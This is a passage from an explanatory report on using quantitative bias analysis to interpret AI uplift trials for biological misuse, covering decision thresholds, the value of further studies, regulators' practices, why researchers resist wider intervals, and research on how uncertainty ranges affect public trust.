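The rules also create different incentives for a company that wants to avoid the cost of safeguards. If it has to add them only when harm is shown, it benefits from running a small trial, which is unlikely to show harm even if it exists. If it has to add them unless harm is ruled out, it benefits from a large trial, but also from leaving biases out of the interval. Weighing expected losses removes the incentive to run an imprecise trial, but the company has to put a number on the harm and could choose a low one.

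For a catastrophic harm, the ratio of the safeguard's cost to the harm it would prevent may matter more than the bias analysis. If the safeguard costs 1% of the harm, the company should act whether the probability is 6% or 27%. If it costs half as much as the harm, the company should wait in either case. With the assumptions used here, bias analysis changes the decision only when the cost is between 6% and 27% of the harm.

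Whichever rule a company chooses, it needs to say which number it will compare with the threshold. Another of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples includes the condition "novice uplift effect of at least 30 percentage points", which could refer to the estimate or the upper limit. In cell culture, the estimated uplift of 14 points and the conventional upper limit of about 29 are both below that threshold. If 55% of people would succeed without AI, the fully adjusted upper limit corresponds to about 34 points, which is above it.

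In his reflections for METR, Righetti argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because building and testing them can take months. He thinks a somewhat higher risk between trials may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten the safeguards later. A company cannot do that after publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, so waiting puts all the future harm at stake. The same uncertainty interval can therefore justify waiting with a hosted model and acting with an open one.

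### Planning the next study

The same calculation can show which study to run next. With all the biases included, the company in the example adds the safeguard and pays 15 units. A new study would help with this decision only if it might show that the safeguard is unnecessary.

An infinitely large repeat of the trial would remove random error but keep the same biases. It would have a 36% chance of bringing the probability of passing the threshold below 15%. The company could then save the 15 units, but would still face an average expected harm of 7.5 units. The repeat is therefore worth 0.36 × (15 − 7.5) = 2.7 units. Here is the same calculation for studies that would settle other questions.

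| What the study would settle | Chance that the company could drop the safeguard | Value in units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The exact effect of contamination | Almost 0% | 0 |
| The exact effect of dropout | 16% | 0.6 |
| All random error | 36% | 2.7 |
| How AI's effect on attackers differs from its effect on students | 44% | 4.0 |
| Whether the odds ratio exceeds 3 | 73% | 11.0 |

If a unit is worth $1 million, even an infinitely large repeat would be worth only $2.7 million to this decision. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to Righetti. A study that fully explained the difference between attackers and students would be worth more, although no real study could do that without recruiting attackers.

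The ranking depends on the distributions. A larger trial would be the better choice if the standard deviation for transport were below 0.337, which is the standard error for chance. Measuring contamination has no value in the table because no plausible amount of it would change this decision, but it could be worthwhile for a different threshold or a trial with more cheating.

To learn how attackers might differ from students, researchers could give some participants larger rewards for success or months of practice with AI. Righetti says most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another AI model for participants to use is straightforward. He suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year and piloting studies now with teams of experts, who are harder to recruit and whose success is harder to define.

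### How drug and health-technology regulators treat bias analysis

The US Food and Drug Administration encourages bias analysis in some drug safety research but doesn't require it. Its current guidance is *M14 General Principles on Planning, Designing, Analyzing, and Reporting of Non-interventional Studies* (2026). Regulators and drug companies from several regions developed the guidance together, and it covers studies that use data such as health records to check the safety of medicines already on sale. It says a plan for quantitative bias analysis "may be useful" for judging the direction and size of biases, both when designing a study and when interpreting results.

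The guidance is not legally binding, and "may be useful" is weaker than "should", which the FDA uses for recommendations. The guidance also excludes randomised trials, so it would not cover the medical equivalent of an uplift trial, but the FDA considers its recommendations applicable to non-interventional studies of how well medicines work.

The FDA's position on quantitative bias analysis has become somewhat more favourable. Its final guidance replaced a July 2024 draft, and the FDA withdrew older guidance from 2013 at the same time (Federal Register, 2026). The Evidence Base, a trade publication, reports that the final guidance discusses quantitative bias analysis at greater length than the draft. The Sentinel Initiative, the FDA's programme for monitoring the safety of medical products, says it is critical to develop methods that quantify bias and to ensure researchers use them when needed.

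Health-technology agencies have to decide from uncertain estimates whether a treatment is worth paying for. England's agency, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), includes quantitative bias analysis in its 2022 framework for real-world evidence as one way to check how robust a study is. But *Application of quantitative bias analysis for unmeasured confounding in cost–effectiveness modelling* found that agencies did not yet use these methods routinely, and that they often disregarded non-randomised evidence because of possible confounding.

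Ignoring such evidence can also lead to mistakes. In that paper's simulated cancer data, the treatment reduced the death rate by 47%, but an unmeasured confounder made the reduction look like 31%. An agency that relied on the 31% figure could reject a treatment that was worth its price. The paper shows how to put bias-adjusted effects into the model that agencies already use to compare a treatment's costs and benefits. The model then runs thousands of times with different values, so the estimated value for money reflects the uncertainty about bias.

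When little is known about a confounder, the paper suggests using a wider range of values or calculating how much confounding would push the cost per unit of health gained above the agency's limit. The agency can then consider whether that much confounding is plausible.

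## Why researchers and decision-makers resist wider intervals

There is good evidence that few researchers use quantitative bias analysis, but that doesn't prove that they resist it, because many may never have learned how. Resistance would mean that people who know about the method avoid it, or ignore its results, because they dislike what it does to their conclusions. The evidence for that is mostly indirect.

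### How rarely researchers use bias analysis

*Probabilistic bias analysis in pharmacoepidemiology and comparative effectiveness research* (Hunnicutt, Ulbricht and colleagues, 2016) found only 15 studies of medical treatments published between 2010 and October 2015 that had given bias parameters probability distributions. *A systematic review of quantitative bias analysis applied to epidemiological research* (Petersen, Ranker and colleagues, 2021) covered every form of bias analysis and found 238 studies from 2006 to 2019, or about 17 a year. Bias analysis became more common over that period but remained rare.

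Researchers rarely use quantitative bias analysis, even where bias is an obvious concern. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Design, Conduct, and Analysis of Externally Controlled Trials*, examined 180 trials that compared patients on a new treatment with patients from outside the trial, usually from earlier years. Such comparisons are not randomised, yet only two of the 180 trials included a quantitative bias analysis.

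Simpler checks are more common in some fields. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* covers 47 studies that used existing records to imitate a trial, of which 36 included sensitivity analyses, which repeat a calculation under different assumptions, and six included an E-value. But *A review on the utility of sensitivity analysis in trauma research* cites an evaluation of 135 articles in major medical and health economics journals that found sensitivity analyses in only 27%. The share was 17% among randomised trials, perhaps because researchers expect randomisation to remove bias. Teams running uplift trials could easily make the same assumption. None of the eleven uplift studies that Gupta and colleagues compared used bias analysis.

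### Unfamiliarity or resistance

In *Quantitative bias analysis methods for summary level epidemiologic data*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) name three obstacles to using quantitative bias analysis: some methods require advanced statistics and programming, some require every participant's data, and reasonable bias parameters can be hard to choose. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues suggest that a past lack of software, limited awareness of existing tools and little coverage in training may also contribute. These explanations are plausible, but neither team surveyed researchers about their reasons.

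The technical obstacles are smaller than they may seem. Shi and colleagues found 57 bias analysis methods that need only published summary figures, and 36 of these use a single fixed value for each parameter. An analyst can do many of these calculations by hand. Analysts have fewer options for harder problems, since only three of the 57 methods handle several biases together.

Petersen and colleagues provide the best evidence that people resist the results of bias analysis. In 60% of the analyses they reviewed, correcting for bias changed the estimate by more than 10%, yet 63% of investigators kept their original interpretation. If both percentages describe the same studies, then in at least 23% of them the estimate changed by more than 10% and the investigators still kept their interpretation.

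A correction that moves a risk ratio from 3.0 to 2.6 changes it by 13%, but researchers can still reasonably conclude that the risk is much higher, so keeping the same conclusion isn't necessarily stubborn. The figure also doesn't show how common resistance is, because researchers who dislike bias analysis would probably not have run one.

No survey appears to have asked AI researchers or policymakers whether they would accept bias-adjusted intervals. The closest evidence comes from Paskov and colleagues' interviews with 16 people. Interviewees suggested that, after a trial, analysts could adjust for participants who ignored their assignment, reweight the data to account for dropout, and audit participants' chat logs. One also recommended estimating the size of an effect instead of only testing its direction. These ideas are close to bias analysis, but the paper's account of them includes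 neither a formal bias analysis nor an objection to one.

The interviewees were aware of bias. Paskov and colleagues left statistical estimation out of their classification of problems because the difficulties people described were about defining effects, identifying their causes and generalising from them. Practitioners therefore seem to worry more about systematic error than about chance, even though their published intervals account only for chance. In AI research, unfamiliarity with quantitative bias analysis is a better-supported explanation for this than resistance to it, though there are several reasons to expect resistance once the method is better known.

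### Time and release schedules

Teams short of time and staff have good reason to skip an analysis that nobody requires. In the reflections that METR published, Righetti says AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. A team of four spent more than a year setting up the Active Site trial, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti considers a shortage of talented people, especially in operations, a bigger barrier to further trials than cost.

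Bias analysis takes little time compared with the rest of a study. With Turner's method of structured elicitation, five assessors would need about 13 hours in total for one study, including the checklist. A study that occupies four people full-time for a year takes roughly 7,000 hours. Even if the modelling and writing took one person another month, bias analysis would add about 2% to that total.

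Validation data are a larger expense, and researchers need to arrange for them before the trial starts. A team that first thinks about grading error after the results are in may have no plans of known quality to measure it with.

The mismatch in timing also makes bias analysis more useful. If trials can't keep up with releases, companies will apply old results to new models, and the conventional interval does not account for the difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues agree that laboratory trials are not viable for every release. They recommend using a few large trials to find out where AI helps, then building benchmarks that developers can run on each new model. This would save time, but inferring laboratory performance from benchmark scores could introduce another bias.

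### Journals and policymakers who want clear answers

A wider interval can make a publishable finding inconclusive. In Greenland's example of antibiotics and sudden infant death, allowing for one unmeasured confounder made the interval include "no effect". If journals and reviewers prefer significant results, authors have a reason to skip that calculation. This explanation is plausible, but none of the reviews of bias analysis tested it.

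Expectations within a field may affect whether researchers report sensitivity analyses. In the evaluation of 135 articles, 31% of those in health economics journals reported one, compared with 20% in medical journals. Health economists often write for agencies that expect to see how a result changes under other assumptions, which may explain the difference. Journals could create the same expectation. They could also decide whether to publish a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results, so that authors would gain nothing from a narrow interval.

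Journals have less influence over AI research. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with interviewees, nine were published, four were under review, and three were unlikely to be published because of commercial or security concerns. Companies also publish trials in their own system cards, where no journal reviewer can ask for a bias analysis or reject a paper for including one.

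Policymakers may prefer narrow intervals for a different reason. Righetti writes that messy evidence is hard to reconcile with their demands for "clean 'yes/no' answers". Biology benchmarks used to provide a clear "no" because AI models did worse than experts, but models now beat experts on most of them, so the benchmarks no longer support that answer. Righetti's remark is one researcher's impression, but the pressure he describes is real because a company must decide whether or not to add a safeguard.

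Decision-makers can reach a yes-or-no decision on uncertain evidence. If the company has agreed on a decision rule in advance, analysts can report the wide interval and the decision the rule produces. Similarly, the British study of antiviral drugs reported an adjusted interval that included the possibility of no benefit, but buying the stockpile was still the better choice in its model. Righetti recommends that companies think ahead about which results would trigger safeguards. Doing so would also make it harder to reinterpret an inconvenient interval later.

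### The fear of losing trust

Researchers may also worry that admitting more uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, 1,122 participants read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, here 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read instead that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated the number and the people who had written the report.

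| Average rating | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 (d = 0.45) | 5.82 (d = 1.17) |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 (d = 0.17) | 3.51 (d = 0.75) |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 (d = 0.02) | 4.19 (d = 0.28) |

Here d is the difference from the first group, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. People noticed the uncertainty in the range, but their trust in the number and its source did not fall significantly. The verbal caveat reduced trust in both, although the drop in trust in the source did not appear again in the second experiment.

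That second experiment is the most relevant to bias analysis because it varied the width of the range. Some participants saw the original range for unemployment, while others saw a range half or twice as wide. Those who saw less uncertainty, whether through a narrower range or milder wording, trusted the source slightly more than those who saw the original version (d = 0.26). Doubling the uncertainty did not reduce trust below the level for the original version.

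Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that, without context, readers may not have known whether a range was wide. The ranges were also narrow by the standards of uplift research, at about 5% either side of the estimate in the original and about 10% in the doubled version.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) used a much wider range in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of those aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, and gave some of them a range of 10% to 34%. The upper limit is 3.4 times the lower one, similar to the ratio of 3.8 for Active Site's conventional interval for cell culture. The range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source. An unquantified caveat again reduced trust in both.

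A researcher who gives a range may lose the trust of some readers even if average trust hardly changes. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number. Their own second experiment, with 2,309 people in the UK, found that ranges had little effect on trust, for either current or projected deaths. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier research on environmental risks, in which 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% took them as a sign of the opposite.

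AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, concludes in its *Paper Summary* of the 2020 experiments that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine". That is fair for the ranges tested, but after all four corrections, the upper limit for cell culture is 9.4 times the lower one, and the decision-makers may be ministers or company executives rather than the general public. The experiments also did not show anyone a conventional interval beside a wider, bias-adjusted one.

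The results for verbal caveats count against avoiding bias analysis to protect credibility. Researchers who avoid it usually write a limitations paragraph instead, which is a verbal caveat. In both sets of experiments, people trusted a number less when it came with a verbal caveat than when it came with a range.

### Who loses from a wider interval

Kerr and colleagues also mention the concern that sceptics or political opponents will use uncertainty to discredit scientists or challenge policy. A company that wanted to delay regulation could point to an interval that includes zero effect and ask for another study. This would work where regulation requires proof of harm, but not where the company has to rule harm out.

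Opponents can cast doubt on a result by suggesting that it might be biased, without calculating anything. Researchers can counter this by quantifying the bias, as Cornfield and his colleagues did in response to sceptics about smoking and lung cancer.

Wider intervals are unwelcome on both sides of a dispute because they make claims harder to prove. In the earlier example of a trial ten times the size of Active Site's, a developer could use the conventional interval to argue that AI does not triple the odds of success, and a critic could use it to argue that AI definitely helps. The bias-adjusted interval supports neither claim, so neither side has much reason to commission the analysis.

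Each side benefits from a bias analysis that corrects only for the biases that help its case. The table below uses the actual cell culture data and the same illustrative distributions as the worked example, changing only which biases are corrected.

| Biases corrected | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Probability that it exceeds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.79 | 0.92 to 3.46 | 6% |
| Participants' expectations only (a developer's selection) | 1.62 | 0.81 to 3.22 | 4% |
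| Contamination and transport only (a critic's selection) | 2.32 | 0.83 to 6.48 | 31% |
| All four | 2.10 | 0.69 to 6.42 | 27% |

If a safeguard is worth its cost when the probability is above 15%, the developer's analysis supports waiting and the critic's supports acting. Every correction in both might be defensible, so a reader would have to notice which biases each analysis left out.

Paskov and colleagues warn that weak studies can produce false confidence or trigger unnecessarily burdensome obligations. False confidence harms the public, while much of the harm from unnecessary obligations falls on developers. A government that cares about both harms has the best reason to demand a complete analysis and to have both sides agree on the list of biases before the trial begins.

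### Describing behaviour instead of testing hypotheses

Romero-Severson and colleagues have a more principled objection to how researchers analyse uplift trials. After their ten-person pilot at Los Alamos, they concluded that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for such studies. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather divide a procedure into segments, record the number and type of mistakes in each, and treat observations of how people use AI as equal in importance to success rates.

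This approach can reveal things that a risk ratio cannot. After seeing ChatGPT describe a red button that did not exist, the Los Alamos team suggested that a model might make misuse harder by refusing to give specific instructions for operating laboratory equipment.

But descriptions can be biased too. Experts at Los Alamos helped volunteers who were stuck, so the team could not see what those people would have done alone. A small descriptive study can also miss rare events. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a treatment group of about 100 to observe successes that occur 1% of the time. With 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one success is 63%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people.

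They also say that uplift studies are not currently used for "go/no-go" decisions that need a single unambiguous answer. This may be true of regulation, but a company with a risk threshold still has to judge whether the uplift is large enough to matter, and it can't do that from a description of people's mistakes alone.

They are objecting to significance tests, which bias analysis doesn't require. Bias analysis estimates how large an effect might be, and detailed observation would improve the estimate. For example, a record of where each participant got stuck would help an analyst judge whether those who dropped out would have succeeded.

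### Manski's account of unwarranted certainty

The economist Charles Manski describes similar habits in *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (2011). He argues that policy analysts regularly express certainty about a policy's consequences when their predictions depend on unsupported assumptions, and he identifies six practices that produce this false certainty. The examples in the table apply these practices to AI and are not his.

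| Practice | Meaning | Example in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | Treating a generally accepted prediction as if it were certainly true | Reading a 95% confidence interval as if it also covered bias |
| Duelling certitudes | Making contradictory predictions from different assumptions | A developer and a critic each give one precise figure for the same model |
| Conflating science and advocacy | Choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion fixed in advance | Picking a contamination rate because it triples the uplift |
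| Wishful extrapolation | Relying on untenable assumptions to extend a result | Assuming that AI helps attackers exactly as much as it helps students |
| Illogical certitude | Drawing a firm conclusion through faulty logic | Taking "no significant difference" as proof that AI does not help |
| Media overreach | Reporting a result prematurely or with exaggeration | Blaming AI for all the money lost to cryptocurrency scams |

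Economists often explain these habits as researchers' responses to incentives. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2020) examines possible justifications for giving in to those incentives. He concludes that unwarranted certainty has some appeal in limited contexts at most and should not be general practice.

Duelling certitudes can also stall a debate. Northwestern University (2026) quotes Manski as saying that both camps in the US debate over climate policy are more certain than the science allows. He proposes treating climate policy like insurance, which people buy to limit the harm from a catastrophe without predicting one. The comparison suits AI safeguards, because a company can have good reason to pay for a safeguard even if the harm is unlikely.

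Manski's argument supports wider intervals, but it also applies to bias analysis. A simulation interval depends on the distributions chosen for the bias parameters, and those choices may also be unsupported. An analyst who reports an interval of 0.69 to 6.42 without explaining the guesses behind it also expresses more certainty than the evidence allows. Manski is known for methods that use weaker assumptions to bound a result, much like the worst-case bounds for dropout.

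### When the case against wider intervals holds

The strongest case for resisting wider intervals is that they may make the evidence worse. Poor guesses about bias can push an estimate further from the truth. The calculations can make personal judgement look like measurement. They can also take time that researchers should have spent designing a better trial.

A correction based on a guess brings an estimate closer to the truth if, on the log scale, it has the right sign and is less than twice the correct size. Suppose the true odds ratio is 2.0 but bias has reduced the estimate to 1.6. The correct adjustment is to multiply by 1.25, but multiplying by any factor between 1 and about 1.56 would still help. Dividing by 1.1 would lower the estimate to 1.45 and increase the error.

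This allows for a fairly large error in the size of the correction but none in its direction. The cancer simulations in *Application of quantitative bias analysis for unmeasured confounding in cost–effectiveness modelling* fit this pattern, since only the badly wrong values, one of them with the wrong sign, increased the bias. The paper supports using these methods when fairly good data are available, but describes their use as questionable when little is known about the confounder. It used only one simulated dataset, of 300 patients, so the size of the improvement could differ elsewhere.

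When the sign of a correction is unknown, an analyst can leave the estimate unchanged and only widen the interval, but the choice of width can then determine the outcome. Suppose the average transport correction for cell culture is zero, because nobody knows whether attackers gain more from AI than students do, and the company again acts if the probability is above 15%.

| Standard deviation for transport | How AI's effect on attackers might compare with its effect on students (95% range) | Probability that the odds ratio exceeds 3 | Decision |
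|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.68 to 1.48 times | 11% | Wait |
| 0.40 | 0.46 to 2.19 times | 16% | Act |
| 0.80 | 0.21 to 4.80 times | 27% | Act |

There is hardly any data for choosing between these rows. If the company reported only "16%", its decision would seem to follow from a calculation when it actually depended on a guess. Hunnicutt and colleagues found that such omissions are common. Most of the studies that simulated an unmeasured confounder did not state the range of plausible values, and most studies of either kind did not discuss the distributions they had used.

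Better reporting would fix that omission, but it wouldn't supply the missing data. An analyst without those data can still calculate how large the bias would have to be to change the decision. After correcting for the biases within the trial, the odds ratio for cell culture is 1.72. AI's odds ratio would have to be about 1.7 times as large for attackers as for students to raise the central estimate to 3. Experts on attackers can then discuss whether a difference that large is plausible, without first agreeing on a distribution for it.

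The concern about wasted effort is strongest before a trial begins. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees rightly said that analysis after the fact can't replace good design. A month spent preventing contamination is more useful than one spent refining the distribution used to model it. Once the trial is over, though, researchers can't improve the design, and the alternative to a bias analysis is usually a limitations paragraph.

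There is therefore a good case for keeping the conventional interval when there is no evidence about the direction of a bias, or when analysts can choose the bias parameters after seeing how each choice affects the result. The case is also good when chance already makes the result useless for the decision, as in the ten-person Los Alamos pilot.

The case against wider intervals is much weaker for a bias like contamination in the Active Site trial, where analysts know the likely direction, can roughly estimate the size from the exit survey, and can make the correction in a few minutes.
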